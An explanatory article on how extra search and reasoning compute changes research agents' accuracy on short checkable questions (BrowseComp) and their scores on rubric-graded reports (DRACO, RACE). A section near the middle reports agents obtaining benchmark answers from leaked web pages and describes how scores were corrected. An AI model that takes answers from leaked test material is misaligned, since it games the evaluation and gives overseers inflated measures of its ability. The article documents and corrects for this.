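# Compute scaling for short checkable answers and for long research reports

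## Short answers, research reports and the ways to spend compute

A research agent is a language model that uses a search engine and a page reader over many steps before it writes an answer. People use these agents mainly to find a single fact that is hard to locate or to write a long, cited report on an open-ended question. For both tasks, the operator can choose how much the agent searches, reads and reasons. Researchers call the total of this work compute, or test-time compute when they need to distinguish it from the compute used to train a model.

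More compute makes agents much more accurate on hard-to-find facts. It is less clear whether it also improves their reports, partly because there is no correct version to compare a report with. Researchers instead score reports against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and usually have another language model, the grader, do the scoring.

### One agent, two tasks

BrowseComp is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. In one of its questions, an agent must find the title of a research publication from a few clues. The publication appeared before June 2023 and touches on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. Chen, Ma and colleagues later collected the web pages that support the answers to about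 two thirds of BrowseComp's questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*.

Searching with the whole question finds few of the supporting pages. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, the best search method they tried placed only 14.5% of those pages among its top five results. So the agent works in a loop. It picks out a clue, searches for it, opens whatever looks promising, notes what it has learned and tries another query. It may go through publications on cheese, tea and fermentation before it reaches *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*, dated May 2023. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) describes one such design, in which the model alternates between searching and browsing while a separate module condenses a long run into a summary.

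From there, the agent needs only three pages to confirm the answer, and anyone who doubts it can check the same pages. The abstract links bread to history, ritual and tradition. A staff page at the Haldia Institute of Technology lists Rahel Suchintita Das as an assistant professor, and a profile of Brijesh Tiwari lists a doctorate from University College Dublin. Grading takes even less work, since the grader only has to compare the agent's title with the title on file.

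The same agent might next get a request from *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of research reports by Zhong and colleagues at the search company Perplexity. A procurement lead for a pharmaceutical cold chain in West Africa wants a comparison of refrigerated transport from Thermo King, Carrier Transicold and off-grid suppliers. The comparison must cover reliability on journeys of at least twelve hours without electricity, remote temperature monitoring, maintenance in Accra, Lagos, Dakar and Abidjan, and the full cost of each vaccine dose delivered to World Health Organization standards.

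The agent starts the cold-chain report with the same loop of searching and reading, but it soon faces choices that the bread question didn't raise. It has to decide which off-grid products to include, whether to believe a manufacturer's figure for battery life, and how to estimate a cost that no page states. It also has to decide when to stop. On the bread question it can stop once every clue fits, but another supplier or price list might always improve the report.

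Some of the finished report is easy to check. A reader can confirm within minutes that a manufacturer lists a service partner in Dakar. Checking the cost per dose takes longer, because the reader has to rebuild a calculation that rests on assumptions about route, load, fuel and spoilage. To find out whether the report has overlooked a better product, the reader would have to repeat much of the research. And it may not be clear whether the recommendation was sound until the procurement lead has bought the equipment and used it through a rainy season.

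### What the two benchmarks contain

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions designed to be difficult for both people and models. Each has a short answer that a grader can check against a key, and an agent's score is the percentage it gets right. The key has a few faults, so perfect accuracy is slightly out of reach. Chen and colleagues set aside 13 questions with ambiguous or multiple answers, including one that asks for the username behind a forum story credited to three usernames. In another case, the question's author had treated two people with the same name as one person.

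DRACO has 100 tasks in ten domains, including law, medicine, finance and shopping. Zhong and colleagues started with 1,000 requests that Perplexity users made in September and October 2025, choosing ones that had left the user dissatisfied. A model removed personal information and then expanded the requests, for instance by adding a professional role, a time span or more things to compare. It expanded a one-line note into the cold-chain task. Domain experts, with a model's help, then wrote a rubric for each task, with 39 criteria on average. About half the criteria cover specific facts that the report must get right. The others cover the breadth and depth of the analysis, the presentation, and the citation of primary sources. The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is a weighted sum of those marks.

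The two benchmarks overlap slightly. One of DRACO's domains consists of needle-in-a-haystack requests, such as who designed the treehouses that Longwood Gardens exhibited in 2008. BrowseComp agents write an explanation with their answer, but the explanation does not affect their accuracy.

### Tokens, budgets and effort

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. InfoQ (2026) puts a million tokens at roughly 750,000 words. A token budget caps how many tokens a model can read and write on one task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything toward this budget, including the pages the model reads, its reasoning and its final answer.

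Anthropic allowed its model Claude Opus 5 between one million and ten million tokens for each BrowseComp question, but at most one million for each DRACO report. This difference matters when comparing the two results, because only the short-answer curve covers budgets above one million tokens.

Most of a budget usually goes to reading. In *DRACO*, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search took in about 691,000 tokens per task on average and generated about 8,000, a ratio of 85 to 1. OpenAI's o3 research agent took in about 45,000 and generated 25,000, and it scored lower (52.1% against 59.8%). An agent can therefore use a larger budget to read much more without writing a longer report.

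Longer runs also cost more money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, and with Opus 4.6's mix of input and output tokens, a 1M-token run costs about $8.40 and a 10M-token run about $84, before any discount for text the model has already processed.

An agent may stop well short of its budget. Within that budget, the reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks and searches. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this setting with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three effort levels. With their best search method, the model made about 2 searches per question at low effort and answered 25% correctly. At medium effort it made nearly 10 searches and answered 38% correctly, and at high effort it made 18 searches and answered 43% correctly.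 Going from medium to high effort added about as many searches as going from low to medium, but raised accuracy less than half as much.

Studies that vary only one of these controls can easily mislead. If an agent stops on its own after 300,000 tokens, raising its cap from 1M to 10M will change nothing, and a flat score curve would be little evidence of what longer research could achieve. Anthropic varied budget and effort separately on BrowseComp. On DRACO it varied effort alone, under a fixed cap just below 1M tokens.

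### One long run or several

The operator also decides how to arrange the work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two arrangements. Sequential scaling (AISI calls it "serial") lets one run continue for longer, so the agent can follow up leads and fix its own mistakes. Parallel scaling splits the same tokens among several shorter runs, in the hope that at least one succeeds.

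After parallel runs, the operator has to get one result from several. This is fairly easy for the bread question. Five runs may produce three different titles, and the operator can take the most frequent one or have a verifier, a model that checks candidates before submission, test each title against the clues. Five cold-chain reports will all differ, so the operator can't pick the most frequent one. The operator can instead merge them, which is itself a writing task, or keep the one that a grader scores highest. Researchers call the second method best-of-N, and its value depends on how well the grader can tell a good report from a mediocre one.

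Agents can also search in parallel and exchange messages as they work. Anthropic tested this with teams of five and ten copies of Opus 5, in which one copy submitted the answer. The team of ten reached 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. Anthropic estimated that the team worked 5.9 times as fast as one agent with a 10M-token budget. Adding agents also raised the cost.

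A long sequential run can exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can hold at once. Even a window of 1M tokens is a tenth of a 10M-token run. Context compaction gets around this limit by replacing earlier work with a summary when the window starts to fill, so the run can continue. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with compaction. The token count that triggers compaction varies between studies. McFadyen and colleagues set it at 130,000, and Anthropic set it at 200,000 for BrowseComp.

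Summaries lose detail, but on some tasks the loss hardly matters. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested much tighter limits on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. GPT 5.6 Sol matched or beat its uncompacted baseline at every setting. Claude Opus 4.5 fell below its baseline only at the tightest setting, compaction at 12,000 tokens, where it scored 1.2 percentage points lower. However, a coding agent can reopen a file if the summary leaves out something it needs. The bread question also tolerates lost detail, because a summary only needs to keep the leading candidates and the clues they satisfy. But a report may draw on fifty pages for exact figures and qualifications, and a summary could drop any of these without the agent noticing. Reports therefore seem more likely to suffer from compaction, though results from software repairs can't establish this.

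### Three claims inside one question

"Do the gains from short answers carry over to reports?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least three claims:

- A report's score rises when the agent has more compute.
- The score rises about as fast, per doubling of compute, as accuracy on short answers does.
- The report becomes better for the person who reads it.

The second claim refers to doublings because gains tend to depend on the ratio by which compute increases, so going from 1M to 2M tokens helps about as much as going from 5M to 10M. Going from 1M to 10M is about 3.3 doublings. If an agent's BrowseComp accuracy rose from 60% to 80% over that range while its DRACO score rose from 60% to 63%, it would gain about 6 points per doubling on short answers and 0.9 on reports. It would be true to say that both improve, but that would leave out the difference in the size of the gains,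 which matters to anyone buying compute.

Scores can also stop rising. AISI found that every model it tested levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders mark with rubrics, while scores on software and cybersecurity tasks kept rising far beyond it. This suggests that scores on other rubric-graded work may level off too, but it doesn't measure report writing, because HealthBench answers are much shorter than research reports and the models had no search tools.

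Rates of improvement are also hard to compare because the two scales have different units. One point on BrowseComp is one more correct answer per hundred questions, while one point on DRACO is a share of weighted criteria, and its size depends on the grader. When Zhong and colleagues had three models grade the same reports, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 13.1 points with Gemini 3 Pro as grader, 11.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.8 with GPT-5.2. All three graders scored the newer model higher, but the measured rate of improvement depends on which grader is used.

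Even if report scores kept pace with short-answer accuracy, readers might not benefit. An agent with a larger budget can meet more criteria by covering more ground, but the procurement lead may then have to find the recommendation in twice as many pages. *FS-Researcher* (2026) offers limited evidence of this from a test on ten requests. When its report-writing agent went from three rounds of research to ten, the reports grew longer, carried more citations and improved on every measured dimension of quality except readability. Length can also affect rubric scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 67.1% on HealthBench, and 57.8% after an adjustment that penalises long answers. Which score better reflects the value of the answers depends on how much one values the reader's time.

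A report can also improve while its score stays the same. Suppose the extra reading turns up a notice that the only repair workshop in Abidjan has closed. If no criterion in the rubric mentions the workshop, the grader gives no credit for the notice, even though it helped the procurement lead avoid a bad purchase.

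## Why more compute finds answers that are easy to check

To get a BrowseComp question right, an agent must find the right answer during its search and then submit it instead of one of the wrong candidates it also found. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, expresses the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it if it does. Extra compute raises the first probability almost automatically, but it raises the second only when a model can check candidates reliably and with little compute, as it can for most BrowseComp questions.

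### Finding the answer at least once

Suppose each run has probability p of finding the right title for the bread question. If the runs are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one finds the title with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one correct answer is 10% for one run, 34% for 4 runs, 81% for 16 and 99.9% for 64. So an agent that fails nine times out of ten will almost certainly produce the right title at least once in 64 attempts. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the share of questions with at least one correct attempt.

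For a single question, coverage rises unevenly. Going from 4 runs to 16 adds 47 percentage points, going from 16 to 64 adds 18, and more runs add almost nothing. But a benchmark contains easy and hard questions, and the easy ones reach the steep part of the curve after fewer runs. The table below shows this for an invented benchmark with four equally large groups of questions.

| Independent runs | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 2% | p = 0.4% | Average |
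|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 4 | 94% | 34% | 8% | 2% | 34% |
| 16 | 100% | 81% | 28% | 6% | 54% |
| 64 | 100% | 99.9% | 73% | 23% | 74% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 64% | 91% |

The average rises by 17 to 20 points each time the number of runs quadruples. By the time scores on the easy questions level off, scores on harder ones have started to rise. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the average is therefore close to a straight line, although none of the curves for the four groups is.

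The line is straight here because each group is exactly five times harder than the one before. Real benchmarks are less regular, but their curves also rise slowly as the number of runs grows over a very wide range. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, modelled the logarithm of coverage as a power of the number of runs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) then showed that the shortfall on any one problem shrinks exponentially, and that the average over a benchmark follows a power law only if enough problems have success rates close to zero. The exponent depends on how densely the success rates cluster near zero. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in runs divides the remaining shortfall by the same factor, so the last few percentage points take far more runs than the first few.

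Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting a model's average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, which is reached only if every question is equally hard. In the table, the average success rate of a single run is 15.6%. The formula would turn that into 93% coverage after 16 runs, but the true figure is 54%. Iyengar gives a real example, in which a small Llama 3 model succeeds in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. The model's success rates on the individual problems give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them.

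More runs can't increase coverage if p is zero, as it may be when the only page that identifies the assistant professor has disappeared from the web.

The formula assumes independent runs, so it applies less directly to one agent that keeps searching. A single agent can rule out titles it has already tried, which should make its later searches more productive than starting over. It can also keep relying on a mistaken reading of a clue for the whole run. In either case, the effect of more compute depends on how the questions vary in difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model used less than its token limit on most BrowseComp questions. Raising the limit from 1M to 10M tokens still improved accuracy, because it made a large difference on the very hard questions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a larger limit, so the agent must also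 be able to make progress late in a run.

### Choosing among the candidates

Coverage counts a question as solved if any run finds the right answer, but a user wants one answer. The simplest way to choose it is to take a vote across the runs. The right title wins if it appears more often than any other, even without a majority. If the wrong runs scatter over dozens of publications, a title that turns up in 10% of runs may well win. But if 30% of runs settle on the same plausible but wrong book about fermentation, the vote will usually choose that book, and adding runs will make the mistake more likely.

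Voting therefore levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling and find that a vote settles within a few dozen samples. A model can find correct answers to many more questions than a vote gets right. In Iyengar's mathematics example, voting stays near 43% while coverage eventually reaches 98%.

A verifier can do better because it examines each candidate instead of counting how often each answer appears. The improvement depends mainly on how often it accepts a wrong candidate. Suppose again that p = 0.1, that the verifier accepts every correct candidate, and that the operator picks one at random when several pass. Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting the right answer after k runs is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where a is the chance that a run produces a correct candidate that passes, and s is the chance that it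 produces any candidate that passes. The factor 1 − (1 − s)^k is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and a/s is the share of passing candidates that are right.

If 10% of candidates are correct and the verifier accepts all of them, along with 2% of the wrong ones, the share it accepts (s) is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, and 85% of accepted candidates are correct (a/s). If it accepts 20% of the wrong ones, s rises to 0.28 and a/s falls to 36%.

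| Independent runs | Right answer found | Right answer submitted, 2% false acceptance | Right answer submitted, 20% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 33% | 26% |
| 16 | 81% | 73% | 36% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 85% | 36% |

With the weaker verifier, runs after the sixteenth don't help. Sixty-four runs produce about 6 correct candidates and 58 wrong ones. The stricter verifier accepts roughly one of the wrong candidates, while the weaker one accepts about 12, twice the number of correct candidates. More runs add right and wrong candidates in the same proportions, so they can't improve the odds of picking a correct one.

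Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that accepting wrong answers caps accuracy, however much compute is used. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, which seems more pessimistic than the results in the table. This is because they penalize accepted wrong answers, so extra attempts can do net harm. Iyengar's formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, and under that assumption extra runs never reduce the expected result.

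Hard questions have the most to gain from extra runs, but they also need an even more reliable verifier. If a single run succeeds only 1% of the time, the limit falls to 34% if the verifier accepts 2% of wrong candidates, and to 5% if it accepts 20%. To get back to about 85%, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 500 wrong candidates.

Rejecting correct answers does less lasting damage than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that rejected half of the correct answers but never accepted a wrong one would roughly double the number of runs needed, but the success rate could still reach the coverage. False rejections can hurt when there are few candidates, however. Iyengar studied a verifier for software repairs with only one attempt per task. Filtering out low-scoring repairs cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier discarded good repairs and had no others to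 replace them.

The calculation also treats false acceptances as independent, though a convincing wrong answer tends to fool a verifier repeatedly. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 51% to 53%, and left accuracy almost unchanged. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure added 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Repeated checking averages out random errors but not errors that the verifiers share.

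Tests can also accept a larger share of wrong answers as the models that produce them improve. On a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from the stronger GPT-4o. An operator who upgrades the agent can't assume that the old false acceptance rate still holds.

### The cost of finding and the cost of checking

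A verifier with web search can look up the evidence for an answer instead of only judging whether it sounds right. It also starts with a name to search for, whereas the original agent had only a few vague clues.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured how much it helps when answers are easy to check. One of their example questions asks for a video game released in 1992, from a series whose first game appeared in a well-known record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the title from these clues may take dozens of searches, but someone who already has a title can check its release date and the rest of the series in a few minutes. Zeng and colleagues call this difference in effort asymmetric verification.

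The researchers tested three open-weight models, GLM-4.5, K2 and Qwen3-2507, on 100 randomly chosen BrowseComp questions, and measured compute mainly by counting calls to the search tool. GLM-4.5 made about 75 calls on average to produce a candidate answer and 18 to check one. K2 made 28 and 11, and Qwen3-2507 made 32 and 11. The gap between finding a correct answer and checking one is probably larger than these figures suggest, because most candidates were wrong, so each correct answer took several times as many calls as each candidate.

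Their verifier is the search agent with different instructions. It lists the conditions in the question, searches for evidence on each, and reports the proportion it confirmed. For the bread question, it would check the date, the subject matter, the number of authors, the post in West Bengal and the doctorate. A book that met four of the five conditions would score 0.8 and rank below one that met all five.

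Zeng and colleagues first tried to improve the agents without a verifier. Raising the cap on tool calls did little, since the agents often stopped long before they reached it. They then tried budget forcing, in which they waited for an agent to answer, gave it more tool calls and told it to explore other approaches. One round more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-2507's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% over several rounds. More budget forcing eventually reduced accuracy. They suggest that the models struggle to reason coherently over very long runs. The instruction to explore other approaches may also lower accuracy, because agents receive it even when their first answer was right.

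Parallel runs found many more answers. With 32 runs per question, GLM-4.5's coverage rose from 16% to 67%. (If the questions had all been equally hard, the formula would have predicted 99.6%.) Voting recovered only part of this:

| Model | Right answer in at least one of 32 runs | Right answer chosen by vote |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 67% | 41% |
| K2 | 43% | 15% |
| Qwen3-2507 | 74% | 22% |

Qwen3-2507 found more answers than GLM-4.5 but selected barely half as many. Its main weakness was choosing answers, though its voting score alone would make it look poor at searching.

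The verifier narrowed this gap with relatively few extra tool calls. With 16 runs, GLM-4.5 reached 35.7% accuracy by voting. Another 16 runs raised accuracy to 40.8% but used about 560 more calls. Checking the original 16 candidates instead, and weighting the votes by the verifier's scores, reached 45% with only about 100 more calls. Each run took about 35 calls and each check about 6, both below the overall averages, but finding a candidate still took over five times as many calls as checking it.

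For their final system, GLM-4.5 Heavy, Zeng and colleagues combined all of these methods. They gave each run one extra round of searching, made 32 runs per question, had a verifier check each candidate several times and kept the one with the highest average score. Accuracy reached 54%, against 19% for a single ordinary run. The verifier accounts for only part of this increase, because the longer and more numerous runs also gave it more correct candidates to choose from. The system probably still discarded the right answer on more than a tenth of the questions, since coverage was already 67% without the extra round of searching.

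The same approach raised Qwen3-2507 from 8% to 29% and K2 from 11% to 24%. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained specifically for this kind of search, went from 43% to 69%. It was good at finding answers but poor at verifying them, so Zeng and colleagues had GLM-4.5 check its answers.

With only 100 questions, the standard error on a score of 54% is about 5 points, and the increase from 19% to 27% amounts to eight questions. The evidence for the verifier's benefit is stronger, because Zeng and colleagues repeated that comparison on three separate sets of 100 questions, with eight runs each. Average coverage was 48.1%, voting scored 31.0%, and choosing the answer the verifier ranked highest scored 39.0%, with little variation between the sets. The verifier closed nearly half the gap between voting and coverage. The models date from 2025, and newer ones answer far more of these questions in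 a single run.

The advantage disappears when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. Zeng and colleagues saw this on another search benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch. One of its questions asks for the maximum context length of OpenAI's codex-1 agent in May 2025. The answer is 192,000 tokens, but knowing that number barely helps someone confirm it, because they have to find the same documentation either way. With eight runs, GLM-4.5 scored 67.6% with voting and 68.0% with a verifier added. The cost per vaccine dose in the cold-chain report is also as hard to check as it is to find.

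### Agents that search as a team

The runs in Zeng and colleagues' system exchange no information until they have finished, whereas Anthropic's teams of Claude Opus 5 agents share what they find as they work. Each agent has the full question, the same search tools, and tools for sending messages and waiting for replies. If an agent finds a promising publication, it can ask a teammate to look up the authors while it continues to search.

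The ten-agent team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. That puts the single agent at about 90.5%, so the team made roughly a third fewer errors than the single agent. Anthropic also tested a different design, in which a lead agent can start helpers at any time and each helper sees only the lead's instructions. This design scored 2.8 points above a single agent with a 10M-token budget.

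Each team member could use up to 1M tokens, so ten agents together had the same maximum as the largest single run, but the teams still cost more. Doubling the team from five agents to ten only raised its speed from 5.6 to 5.9 times that of the 10M-token single agent. Anthropic calculated these times from token counts and the measured duration of tool calls. It ran the tests on a pre-release configuration of the model, so it advises using the results to compare arrangements and not as absolute scores.

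Earlier Claude models show gains of a similar size. R&amp;D World (2026) collected the figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 from Anthropic's publications.

| Model | Single agent | Several agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 points |

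Anthropic changed the team design between models, so the differences don't establish a trend. With Opus 4.6, for example, the lead agent had no search tools and could only delegate. The room for improvement is also shrinking. An agent that answers 90% of questions correctly can gain at most 10 points, and slightly less on BrowseComp because its answer key has faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no BrowseComp section but keeps DRACO.

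The results don't show how much of the improvement came from finding more answers and how much from choosing better among them. Communication could help with either. Agents that report dead ends save teammates from repeating them, and a second agent may catch a condition the first overlooked. But teammates aren't independent, and one agent's confident mistake can mislead the others, so the formula for separate runs doesn't predict how a team will perform.

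### Answers that leak onto the web

An agent with web access may also find the answer to a benchmark question without doing the research. BrowseComp has been public since 2025, and some web pages contain its questions with their answers. An agent that lands on one of these pages gets the answer and can see that it belongs to the question.

Leaked answers could make compute look more useful than it is. If each run has a small chance of finding a leaked answer, the chance that at least one run does so grows with the number of runs, by the same formula as for finding the answer legitimately. Part of the score gain from a larger budget would then come from leaks.

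Anthropic's published corrections are small. In March 2026, it applied an improved detection method to its results for Claude Opus 4.6. In the best single-agent configuration, the method flagged three more questions that the model had answered by unintended means. Anthropic marked all three wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent test, the method flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the pages responsible and reran those questions. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

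Both scores fell by about a quarter of a point, but the procedures were different. Eight reruns succeeded, so marking a flagged answer wrong may penalize an agent that would have found it anyway. If Anthropic had treated the multi-agent test like the single-agent one, the score would have dropped by nearly 0.9 points, which is still much less than the multi-agent gain of 2.8 points. For Opus 5, Anthropic searched the finished multi-agent runs for leaks and counted every flagged question as incorrect.

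For Opus 4.6, however, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. It left the original scores for smaller token budgets unchanged, so the corrections can't be used to tell whether leaks became more common as the budget grew.

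## How a research report gets a score

A grader can mark a BrowseComp answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Before anyone can mark a report, someone has to decide what makes one report better than another. A better report might contain more relevant facts, make fewer errors, analyse the evidence more soundly, cite better sources or be easier to read. Extra research can improve some of these qualities and leave others unchanged or worse, so the score depends on which qualities count and how much.

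### Two reports on the same request

In this example, two agents answer the cold-chain request from West Africa. Their reports and marks are fictional. The short report is three pages long and compares Thermo King, Carrier Transicold and one off-grid supplier. All its figures are right. It recommends a unit that keeps vaccines cold for 16 hours without power and shows how it calculates the cost per dose, but it leaves out maintenance in Abidjan.

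The long report is 14 pages long. It covers five off-grid products and maintenance in all four cities, has five times as many citations, and explains its cost calculation just as clearly. But it says one unit runs for 20 hours without power, although the manufacturer lists 10, and on page 11 it recommends that unit for journeys of at least 12 hours.

The long report has more relevant facts and citations, but the short report is easier to read and has fewer errors and a sounder conclusion. A procurement lead who plans to act on the recommendation is better off with the short report, but one who wants a list of suppliers to call might prefer the long one, since the supplier would probably correct the running time.

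Real reports differ in similar ways. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) sorted the statements in agents' reports into right, wrong and unknown. Reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent averaged about 87 statements, of which 67 were right and 4 were wrong. DeepSeek's averaged 25, with 19 right and 2 wrong. The share of right statements was almost the same (76.6% and 76.4%), but Gemini's reports had over three times as many right statements and more than twice as many wrong ones. In *DRACO*, switching Perplexity's agent from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised its overall score from 67.2% to 70.5% but lowered its score for breadth and depth of analysis from 73.1% to 66.0%.

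Benchmarks differ in how they divide quality into dimensions. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work requests, has seven dimensions, including whether the report accomplishes the user's task, while DRACO has four. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores redundancy separately, which matters if more compute mainly produces longer reports.

These dimensions overlap. The wrong running time is a factual error that also ruins the recommendation. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that evaluators can't fully separate the dimensions, and tells them to consider only one at a time. On serious topics such as news and history, it also requires them to automatically reject a report with a factual error. Under that rule, the long report might get no credit for its wider coverage. Most benchmarks instead add up good and bad points, so a report's strengths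 can make up for an error.

### Weighted yes-or-no criteria

The weighted sum behind a *DRACO* score covers both positive and negative criteria. Positive criteria describe things the report should contain and add to the total. Negative criteria describe mistakes, so meeting one lowers the total. An unmet criterion adds nothing. The calculation is:

raw score = sum of the weights of all met criteria

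normalized score = 100% × max(0, min(1, raw score ÷ sum of the positive weights))

Here is how the two reports would fare on an invented rubric with five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the recommended unit's running time correctly | +10 | Met | Unmet |
| Covers maintenance in all four cities | +8 | Unmet | Met |
| Compares at least three off-grid products | +6 | Unmet | Met |
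| Shows how it calculates the cost per dose | +6 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a unit that can't run for 12 hours without power | −12 | Unmet | Met |
| Raw score | | 16 | 8 |
| Normalized score | | 53% | 27% |

The positive weights add up to 30, so the short report scores 16/30, or 53%. The long report earns 20 points and loses 12, so it scores 8/30, or 27%. Without the negative criterion, the long report would score 67% and win, so the ranking depends on whether the rubric's author thought of this mistake.

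Zhong and colleagues also publish an unweighted pass rate, which counts the positive criteria a report meets and the negative ones it avoids. Both reports pass three of the five criteria, for a rate of 60%. The pass rate doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights, but a recommendation that could spoil a shipment of vaccines lowers it no more than a missing supplier does.

Benchmark designers weight criteria very differently. The guidelines for *ResearcherBench* (2025) give 3 points to criteria that are central to the question, 2 to supporting ones and 1 to those that are nice to have. In *DRACO*, no positive criterion is worth more than 20 points. Penalties typically range from 10 to 25 points outside medicine, but a report loses at least 50 for harmful clinical guidance and can lose 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. The normalized score can't fall below zero, so after a penalty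 this large, improvements in the rest of the report may not raise it.

Only 415 of the 3,934 criteria in DRACO's rubrics are negative, and negative criteria are even rarer for facts. An average rubric has 20.5 criteria on factual accuracy, of which only 0.4 are negative. Most of the factual criteria therefore give credit for stating a particular fact correctly. If a report gets some other fact wrong, it loses no points unless the rubric has a general criterion against false or unsupported claims and the grader applies it. An agent will gain points by using extra compute to find more of the listed facts, but may gain few or none by using it to remove errors.

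A yes-or-no verdict also gives no partial credit. A report that covered maintenance in three cities would get the same mark for that criterion as one that covered none. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested a scheme with a middle verdict, "partially satisfied", as well as the yes-or-no scheme. In Huang, Yan and colleagues' *DRBench Pro* (2026), the grader also chooses among three verdicts, but the scoring program counts a partial one as a failure. This is because model graders agreed with people more closely on two levels than on three.

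### Marks relative to a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that grades reports one at a time tends to give them all high marks. In its method, RACE, the grader marks each report alongside a reference report on the same task. The benchmark has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English.

RACE has four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The scoring works as follows:

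1. The grader reads the task and decides how much each dimension should count. It does this several times, and the program averages the weights.
2. For each dimension, the grader writes criteria for that task and assigns them weights that add up to 1.
3. A model removes the citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can distort the marks.
4. The grader reads the report and the reference together and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
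5. The program combines the marks into one weighted mark per report.
6. The final score is the report's mark divided by the sum of its own mark and the reference's mark.

The final score is target / (target + reference). The weights in the next table come from the example Du and colleagues give the grader, a study of whether to invest in electric vehicle charging stations. The marks are invented.

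| Dimension | Weight | Reference | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Weighted mark | | 7.65 | 6.15 | 7.65 |
| Final score | | | 44.6% | 50.0% |

This time the long report scores higher. The grader has no manufacturer's page to check, and the report no longer includes the citation that might have led to one. The grader would detect the wrong running time only if it already had information about the product or if the reference report gave a different figure. It would then probably lower the mark for insight, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

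A score of 50% means that the report is as good as the reference, not that it is half right. Du and colleagues took their references from Gemini's research agent in April 2025. When they tested the same product, it scored 48.9%, about as expected when a system is compared with itself. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) still used the April 2025 references to evaluate Meituan's own agent in September 2026.

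Dividing by the sum also compresses the scale. If the long report gained one mark out of ten on every dimension, its weighted mark would rise to 8.65 but its final score only to 53.1%. Even a report with perfect marks would score 56.7% against this reference. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences and ignore the absolute values. A three-point gain on RACE may therefore be a larger improvement than a three-point gain on DRACO.

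The grader marks the reference again in every comparison, so the reference's mark can also vary. A report's score can therefore change just because the grader gave the reference a higher or lower mark.

### Checking the citations

RACE ignores citations, so Du and colleagues check them separately with a method called FACT. A model lists every statement in the report that cites a web page. If several statements cite the same page for the same fact, it keeps only one. FACT then retrieves the text of each cited page, and a model decides whether the text supports the statement.

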